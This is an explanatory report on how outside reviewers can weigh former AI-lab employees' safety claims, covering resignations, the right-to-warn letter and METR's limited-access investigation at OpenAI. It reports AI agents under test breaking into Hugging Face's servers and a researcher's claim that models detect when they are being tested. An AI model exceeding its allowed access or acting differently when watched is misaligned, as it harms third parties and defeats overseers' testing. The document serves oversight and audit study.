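# Former employees of AI developers as sources on safety practice

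## What former employees can add to an outside safety review

Outsiders learn how AI companies handle safety partly from former employees. Since 2024, researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and said publicly that safety work there falls short. "Former employee" here includes people who resigned, were dismissed or were made redundant. An outside reviewer of a company's safety claims has to decide how much weight to give their statements, which depends partly on what the reviewer can find out by other means.

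The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. Twelve companies had such a framework in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI itself.

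A reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that examines whether its safety claims are true. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, does this work, and accounting firms, law firms or academics could too. Reviewers may ask whether the company follows its safety framework, or whether following it fully would keep the risks down. Former employees have opinions on both questions, and they may also know facts about whether the company follows the framework.

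### Written policy and daily practice

Suppose a framework commits the developer to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. From the framework and the report that accompanies the launch, a reviewer can learn that the company planned tests and says it ran them. The reviewer still wouldn't know whether the tests had finished when executives decided to launch, or whether someone on the safety team objected and who overruled them. It would also be unclear whether safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, were running on every route by which customers could reach the model or only on the main one. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information seldom includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

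Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four tiers. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as process documents and approval emails, helps a reviewer establish that a control exists. The reviewer needs operational information to learn whether the control works day to day. This comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish. Technical information consists of system logs, test results and the models themselves. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an audit without operational access cannot test whether controls are effective in the real world.

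Loose wording in the frameworks widens the gap. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause from Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model. The clause permits consultation but doesn't require it, so the company can't breach it. A former employee who took part in those decisions could still tell a reviewer whether anyone asked an outside expert and what happened to the answer.

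### Why current staff may hold back

Interviews with current staff are a normal part of auditing, and Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from upper management. But the same paper describes self-censorship as a serious limit on what a review can find, for reasons that are not specific to AI companies.

Employees may stay quiet because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or because they doubt that speaking up will change anything. Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, found fear of retaliation, social pressure and distrust that anyone would act on the report, each in 40–80% of cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. The study covers only people who did report, so it cannot show how many others the same fears kept quiet. The extent of the danger at OpenAI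 is disputed. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that one of the three understood the reason for his dismissal to be how he had communicated with METR, while the company says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Employees who own shares in the developer, or hope to, also share a financial interest in avoiding review findings that would delay a launch. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees acted dishonestly as a group when the reward was collective, and they suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's market value could act as such a reward. This incentive can influence employees without anyone ordering them to be dishonest.

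Employees also have legal reasons to be cautious. They may have signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to disclose the employer's non-public information, and may not know whether an interview with an outside reviewer would breach it. A review might also find proof that the developer knew of a possible harm and did not respond, which could support a negligence claim against the company. An employee who understands this has a motive to be vague about certain things, even without wishing to deceive anyone.

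A developer can reduce all of these pressures, and Homewood and colleagues list ways to do so: anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection, and a plain explanation of what staff may tell the reviewer. But the company under review decides whether to provide most of them.

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones because the old employer can no longer dismiss them or block a promotion, and they do not have to face colleagues the next day. But they may still have reasons to hold back. A confidentiality agreement usually continues after the job ends. Someone with vested equity (shares or units already earned) still gains when the company's value rises. Most people also need another job, quite possibly at a rival developer whose managers have read the criticism. Beri found that whistleblowing harmed career prospects in 43–57% of cases. A reviewer therefore has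 to establish how freely each former employee can speak.

Restrictions on former employees can do more than protect the company from embarrassment, because some of what they know would help a competitor or a thief. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a clear process for safe reporting can support accountability while guarding against the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of security information.

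### What reviewers could see at OpenAI

A case from 2026 gives some idea of how much outside reviewers learn when a developer gives them access. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of access.

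Three investigators did the review, two from METR and one from Redwood on contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and the parties agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. Over the six days they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers "in some depth". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it estimated was worth about $400,000.

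OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published text, except for a high-level description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the places METR marks. METR also admits that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

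The extra visits mattered a great deal. Until the third one, the investigators had about 285 records of agent runs, which by OpenAI's own count covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but a reviewer on the original two-day schedule would have seen less than a third of the evidence. The investigators learned how much was missing only through their own checks.

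The agreement's exclusions matter more here. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company had investigated the incident, or whether its planned fixes would work. Before the investigation began, METR had argued for a broader scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the incident and uses its limits to argue that nobody has yet settled how much authority an outside auditor should have.

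A former employee might help with the omitted topics. An engineer who worked on monitoring at OpenAI that July and has since left could say which alarms were switched on. A researcher who left in 2024 could say nothing about the incident, but could describe how managers treated warnings that year, which the investigators could not have observed on a visit in 2026.

Reviewers have gained more access since then. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Control over publication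 is still contested. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred people, holds that evaluators must keep full editorial control. A few weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. If reviewers do work beside staff for months at a time, they will depend less on former employees to learn what happens from now on, but will still need them to learn about earlier years.

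### Four kinds of claim

A former employee's account of a developer usually contains claims of very different quality, so it helps to consider them one at a time. For example, a reviewer might hear about a launch from a woman who ran safety tests at a frontier developer and has since left.

A former employee can give a reviewer first-hand observations, meaning things she saw, did, or heard directly from the person responsible. She might say, "My tests for biological weapons risk were still running on the morning the executives approved the launch." She could be lying or have the date wrong, but the reviewer can try to check by asking the developer for the test logs and the record of the approval, and by looking for a second person who was there. If the developer refuses to share the records, the reviewer can still ask it a yes-or-no question about the event.

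She goes on, "A friend on the security team told me that the head of research had overruled her objection." This is a second-hand report, meaning something she learned from a colleague or a document and did not witness. The reviewer should treat it as a lead and try to reach the friend. The reviewer should also find out where other people heard the same story, because three former employees who all heard it from that friend count as only one witness.

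When a former employee says "The company was reckless about that launch", she is making a judgement that no log can settle. A reviewer can ask which facts it rests on, check them, and find out whether colleagues who knew the same facts judged them differently. The opinion of someone who has run safety tests for years is informative, but it can't replace missing facts, however senior she was.

Finally, a former employee may offer a forecast, such as "Within two years this company will release a model that it cannot control." The reviewer can note the date and exact wording, ask for the reasoning, and check the forecast in two years. Whether or not it comes true, the forecast is almost no use for deciding whether the tests had finished by the morning of the launch.

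Former employees often mix observation and judgement in the same statement. "They rushed the tests" might combine the observation that testing took a week with the judgement that a week was too short. The developer may well accept the first and reject the second. In that case, a reviewer who marks the whole statement "disputed" discards a fact on which both sides agree.

### Three doubts about people who leave

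The most common doubt about former employees is that a grievance may bias their accounts. Someone who lost an argument or their job has a reason to portray the company badly, so a reviewer should be careful with their judgements and alert to what they leave out. A grievance matters much less when test logs can confirm the claim. The person may also be angry because of what they saw at the company.

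A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Their knowledge window, the period in which they had direct access to the practice they describe, may have closed well before their last day if they changed teams. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A former employee's description of a 2024 launch may still be accurate about 2024, but a reviewer who wants to use it against the developer's safeguards in late 2026 needs separate evidence that the practice has continued.

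The third doubt concerns confidentiality obligations that remain after someone leaves. A former employee bound by them may describe the mood of a meeting but leave out the test result it was about. A reviewer can't tell from silence alone whether the person had nothing to report or was forbidden to report it, so the reviewer has to find out what the person was free to say before drawing any conclusion from the silence.

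## What departing researchers have said in public since 2024

Former employees have criticised AI developers on social media, in newspaper essays, at a Senate hearing and in a court brief. Most of these critics worked at OpenAI. They often judge company priorities and make forecasts about AI, but seldom report a specific lapse they saw themselves. Other researchers have left on good terms, or over matters other than safety.

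### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 after a little over three years there. He and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led Superalignment, a team researching how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Leike's thread on X, where he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it, but he did not mention the computing shortage.

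Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before, after about two years as a governance researcher. On LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, he gave his reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans. In June, when he and others published the right-to-warn letter, Kokotajlo told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India, inside its Bing search engine, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

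In August, after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone and that the company was marginalising those who cared most about the subject. He could count departures from public announcements and talk to friends, but he could no longer see what was happening inside the company. OpenAI did not comment.

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, towards the end on Superalignment. He announced his resignation on 15 February 2024 in a short notice that gave no reason, and answered "no comment" when asked why. Seven months later he described his concerns to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had put speed of deployment ahead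 of rigour, that AGI might arrive in as little as three years, and that he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions about it. No OpenAI representative testified at the hearing.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He announced his departure on Substack, where he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the world was ready for AGI. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he meant roughly that nobody could yet develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and to general benefit. Brundage didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial, he wrote. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI disbanded his team but offered to support his new work. Brundage is also first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

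Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards and has since testified in court about the company. In a Substack post covered by TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she cited a change in workplace culture after many important colleagues had left. She thought she could do more for safety from outside.

### An X post and a court brief in 2025

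Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years and announced his departure on X the following January. He had led safety research and programmes for product launches, but his post was about the whole industry rather than particular products. OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* quotes him calling a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He said that no lab knew how to align AI, or keep it working toward human goals, and that racing made it less likely anyone would find out in time. Fortune (2025) asked him for more details and got no immediate answer.

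Adler gave more detail that October in a New York Times essay about OpenAI's plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. He wrote that in 2021 he had found a customer's role-playing game, built on OpenAI's models, full of sexual fantasies, and that the company then decided not to allow erotic uses. Altman had said that OpenAI could now relax its restrictions because it had dealt with serious mental health problems among users. Adler asked the company to publish evidence that it had done so.

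In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo and Saunders, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would betray the company's mission if its nonprofit parent lost control of the business. Their evidence included first-hand accounts that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit's control as essential and that staff had used it as a selling point when recruiting. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and the mission would stay the same. The brief is useful for studying OpenAI's governance but contains little about how the company tested its models.

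### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had been at the company for more than two years when he posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X on 9 February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril", a phrase that CNN (2026) and many other outlets quoted, but he blamed a set of connected crises and not AI alone. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Sharma didn't specify why he was leaving. The nearest he came to a criticism was that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". It isn't clear from the letter whether he meant a decision about a dangerous model or ordinary working life. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

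Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times two days later. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising built on those confidences could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected these promises to erode because advertising gave the company "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026), but she did not allege that OpenAI had already broken them.

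That same week, KFGO, an American radio station, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Even if she did oppose the release, that may not be why OpenAI fired her.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who answered him

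Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He said both were racing to build AI that improves itself and were gambling with everyone's lives.

His criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic differed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He considered the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic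 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. According to CTech, he suggested that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Axios interviewed Coxon the day after his post. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, and that people who work with them see this every day. Axios' *Scoop* also reports that he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

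Two current Anthropic researchers replied publicly to the thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" about one claim, that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to get one. But he believed the company was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility.

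Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the thread was well worth reading. He agreed that developers think their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and said that senior staff tend to be the most concerned. He also agreed with Coxon that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. Marks wrote that existing methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it. He said that many staff badly want to slow down, and he had signed an open letter to that effect that July.

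Neither Hubinger nor Marks repeated Coxon's verdict that the companies were acting irresponsibly or described a safety rule that Anthropic had broken. Coxon had also written that people building AI think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (about 2030), but Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036 and Marks gave no date.

The companies said very little. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) got no immediate comment from either company. When Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman asked Anthropic for a response for CNN's *‘Gambling with our lives’*, the company pointed them to a second post by Hubinger. In it, he wrote that Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges the concern but finds little chance of present AI gaining that kind of power. The CNN article gives his estimate as under 10%, but he had written over 10%, so his original post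 is the better source to cite.

Coxon's post warning about AI drew more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act urgently. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) described Coxon as a former safety researcher, although his job had been to help train the models. He does not appear to have testified to Congress. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to speak to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies.

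### Dismissals and David Robinson's essay in October 2026

At the start of October The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. Chan, who described the same dismissals, said one of the three believed his contacts with METR were the reason. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had confirmed that all three handled sensitive information outside its procedures, breaking the trust its work depends on. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, replied that the company had not disclosed enough. He accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Outsiders can't tell which version is right unless OpenAI or the researchers disclose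 what the information was.

David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October explaining why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on its safety team and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches. Sources differ on how large a part he had in the company's safety framework. The 爱范儿 article says he led the drafting of the current version, while *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says he took part in it.

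Robinson criticized the culture of AI development. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He thought this approach was becoming too dangerous as models grew more capable, and cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He asked readers to imagine AI agents acting like ransomware gangs that never sleep and lock up hospitals' computer systems.

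David Robinson proposed that frontier developers run themselves like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough overlapping safeguards that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He doubted that new rules and laws would be enough by themselves. A week later he told NPR's Scott Simon that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). But he also said his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices".

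OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International notes that in the preceding weeks the company had cancelled a model over problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models. Shelving a finished model is compatible with Robinson's claim that earlier launches were too hurried, but it is evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put the launch first.

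### People who left for other reasons

Sutskever resigned from the same team in the same week as Leike, but said he was "confident" that OpenAI would build safe AGI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman the previous November, so few readers took his farewell as a full account of his views. A reviewer who quotes Leike on the state of Superalignment should still mention that its other leader publicly expressed confidence in the company.

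Counts of departures can also mislead, because not everyone who leaves is protesting. Among the safety researchers whose exits Fortune listed alongside Kokotajlo's comments was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who left for Anthropic in August 2024. Schulman had written that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on Superalignment, was on a two-year leave from his university. He explained in *Openness on OpenAI*, a blog post from the week after Leike's resignation, that his leave was due to end that summer anyway.

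Other departing researchers had complaints that a safety review would not cover. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported Brundage's exit alongside allegations from Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. Hitzig's objection to advertising is closer to safety, since she feared that it would harm users, but it has little to do with the catastrophic risks that most safety frameworks address.

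Some former employees have voiced few complaints. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote in a long blog post that he thought his colleagues were sincerely trying to do the right thing, and that more people worked on safety than outsiders supposed. In his view, most of that work concerned practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, and less of it concerned theoretical ones such as an AI that seeks power. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted friendly farewells on X when they left in the week of Hitzig's essay, although Tech Brew noted that Musk made it sound as if he had decided on at least one of the departures.

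Former Google researchers have given fewer well-known public accounts. Axios mentions researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, but names none of them. The best-known case predates 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, and he stressed that the company had acted very responsibly. Nolan observes that most public criticism has been aimed at OpenAI. This may be because OpenAI's practice was worse, but also because more people left it and found journalists interested in hearing from them.

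### How much of this is observation

The table sorts the main claims of the ten best-known critical accounts, including the joint court brief, into the four kinds described earlier. Some placements are debatable, because a short public statement often doesn't show how the speaker knows what they claim.

| Account | First-hand observation | Second-hand report | Judgement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
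| Leike, 2024 | His team was short of computing power | | Products took priority over safety culture | |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | OpenAI marginalises its safety staff | OpenAI will not behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
| Saunders, 2024 | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | | OpenAI put speed ahead of rigour | AGI could arrive within three years |
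| Brundage, 2024 | | | No developer is ready for AGI | |
| Adler, 2025 | A customer's game filled up with sexual content in 2021 | | The race to AGI is a very risky gamble | Racing makes a timely solution less likely |
| Court brief, 2025 | OpenAI recruited staff by citing the nonprofit's control | | Ending that control would betray the mission | |
| Sharma, 2026 | Values often failed to govern actions, with no example | | The world is in peril | |
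| Hitzig, 2026 | | | OpenAI is repeating Facebook's mistakes | OpenAI will come to override its rules on ads |
| Coxon, 2026 | Models know when someone is testing them; no compromise of safety seen at Anthropic to outlast rivals | | Neither company acts responsibly | Racing will force companies to cut corners |
| Robinson, 2026 | OpenAI moves straight from one launch to the next | | AI companies are not nearly careful enough | Failures will do more harm as models improve |

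Every account contains a judgement, and six contain a forecast. Only Leike and Saunders describe a specific failing in safety or security that they could have seen firsthand. The sexual content Adler found was a real problem, but OpenAI acted on it. Kokotajlo's story about India is specific enough to check, although he heard it from other people.

Leike's claim is the easiest to test. OpenAI must have records of how much computing power Superalignment requested and received, and a reviewer could compare both with the 20% pledge. Saunders named the model at risk and described who could have taken it, but he said only that the weaknesses lasted for "long periods". A reviewer would need dates from him before asking OpenAI for its access records.

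Forecasts vary widely, even among people with years of inside experience. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and later chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50% in an article for Time. Hubinger's figure was above 10%. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher said 5%, or 10% when asked about humans losing control of advanced AI. These numbers cover different periods and slightly different outcomes, so they are only a rough guide to how worried informed people are.

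Specific allegations may be scarce because lapses are rare, because confidentiality agreements cover them, or because most former employees worked too far from the decisions to see any. The press also influences which statements get attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer, The Next Web, CNN and Fortune all put Coxon's phrase about gambling with lives in their headlines. A reviewer would be more interested in his remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in this way, but it got much less attention.

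### Coxon and Robinson compared

Coxon called Anthropic irresponsible in his post, then said in an interview that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Both statements can be true if he objects to building the technology at all under present conditions.

Coxon's judgement rests on facts that Hubinger and Marks largely accept. Anthropic is trying to build systems that many of its own staff think could kill everyone, and it carries on partly because it expects rivals to build them less carefully. Coxon thinks this makes the company irresponsible, while Hubinger thinks it is doing its best. A reviewer should report this as a disagreement about values and strategy.

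The remark to Axios is different because it reports what Coxon saw, and it slightly favours Anthropic. It is modest evidence, because he was there for four months, worked on training models rather than testing them for danger, and spoke only about compromises made to outlast competitors. The Next Web notes that Anthropic had dropped one of the commitments in its safety framework in February, before he joined. People disagree about whether that compromised safety, but Coxon could not have seen it from inside.

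His remark also leaves out OpenAI, where he spent most of the three years. His comments about OpenAI are about its staff, who he thinks don't take the stakes seriously enough. A reviewer interviewing him could usefully repeat the Axios question about OpenAI and ask what he saw there that led him to think this of his colleagues.

Robinson worked much closer to what a reviewer wants to know. Someone who oversees twelve safety reports learns when the test results arrived, how long staff had to write them up, and what changed between the first draft and the published version, so he is a direct witness to how the reports were prepared. He would know less about how the tests went, because other people ran them and passed him the results, and his account of a particular test's quality may therefore be second-hand.

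The published excerpts and summaries of his essay include little of this knowledge. The only specific failure they mention is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already disclosed. OpenAI could also accept his description of the launch schedule and still maintain that the schedule left enough time for safety work.

Robinson's criticism also applies partly to his own work. If OpenAI did not take enough care over its launches, readers may reasonably wonder whether the twelve reports made the company look more careful than it was. He may have pushed for franker wording and lost, or the reports may be accurate and the problem may lie elsewhere. A reviewer could go through the reports with him and ask, for each launch, whether anyone requested more time and what answer they got. The reviewer could also ask which reports, if any, he would now correct.

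## The right-to-warn letter of June 2024 and what became of its demands

Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two of the former OpenAI employees quoted above, also signed the best-known joint statement by AI company staff. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), which called on AI companies to let their staff speak about risks without punishment.

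| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. So did Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there after an earlier job at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

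### The argument and its weak points

The signatories begin by arguing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate governance structures won't change that. The rest of their argument has five premises.

The first is that companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. This is hard to dispute for test results. It is less convincing for the largest risks, such as losing control of a future system, because the companies may not know how likely those are either. An employee can reveal that a safeguard failed, but probably hasn't seen a non-public estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

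The signatories also say that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. This premise is now the most outdated. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give theirs to the EU's AI Office. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. But a framework describes what a company plans to do, so publishing it reveals few of the test results that the signatories had in mind.

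The third premise is that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold companies accountable to the public. Directors can demand documents and dismiss the chief executive, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, gave a reason to doubt that boards fill this role a few days before the letter came out. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, quote her as saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, even the directors depended on what staff were willing to tell them. Outside testers are a better counterexample to the premise today than they were in 2024, now that METR has begun working inside Anthropic.

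The letter's fourth premise is that broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that may be failing to address them. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the signatories were voicing concerns publicly in the letter itself. OpenAI has also insisted that it never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Confidentiality agreements mainly keep employees from sharing the details that support their concerns, which leaves outsiders with only the employees' opinions to go on.

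The letter's last premise is that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Replacing illegality as the test is difficult. A law gives the employee, the company and a judge the same standard, but the letter does not define "risk-related" concerns, which could include almost any disagreement about a launch, even one that the employee lost for good reasons.

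Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is odd, because the signatories did not trust companies to share safety information voluntarily, yet asked the same companies for voluntary promises. The best defence of this is that a published promise gives staff and reviewers something to check the company's conduct against.

### What the letter is evidence of

The letter is mainly evidence of obstacles to speaking out. The signatories knew first-hand which agreements they had signed and whether they feared retaliation, though they attributed that fear only to "some of us". In OpenAI's case, press reports support them. VentureBeat reported that Kokotajlo had given up vested equity to be free to criticise the company, and that leaked documents published by Vox had already exposed its strong-arm tactics towards people who left.

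The letter says very little about safety practice itself. It names no model, test or launch, and its closest approach to an allegation is that companies "may be failing to address these issues", so a reviewer can't cite it to show that OpenAI skipped a test. It is more useful for interpreting employees' silence. If a company's contracts discouraged criticism in early 2024, the lack of public complaints from its staff then is weak evidence that its safety work was sound.

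The letter also provides little evidence about contracts at companies other than OpenAI, since only two signatories had worked at Google DeepMind and only one at Anthropic. The three endorsers could vouch that the risks were serious, but they had no special knowledge of what OpenAI asked its staff to sign.

### The four commitments

The signatories called on companies to commit to four principles:

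1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that prohibits disparagement or criticism over risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will set up a way for staff, including those who have left, to take such concerns to the board, to regulators, and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. The process must be verifiably anonymous.
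3. It will support a culture of open criticism and allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or such an organisation, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property have appropriate protection.
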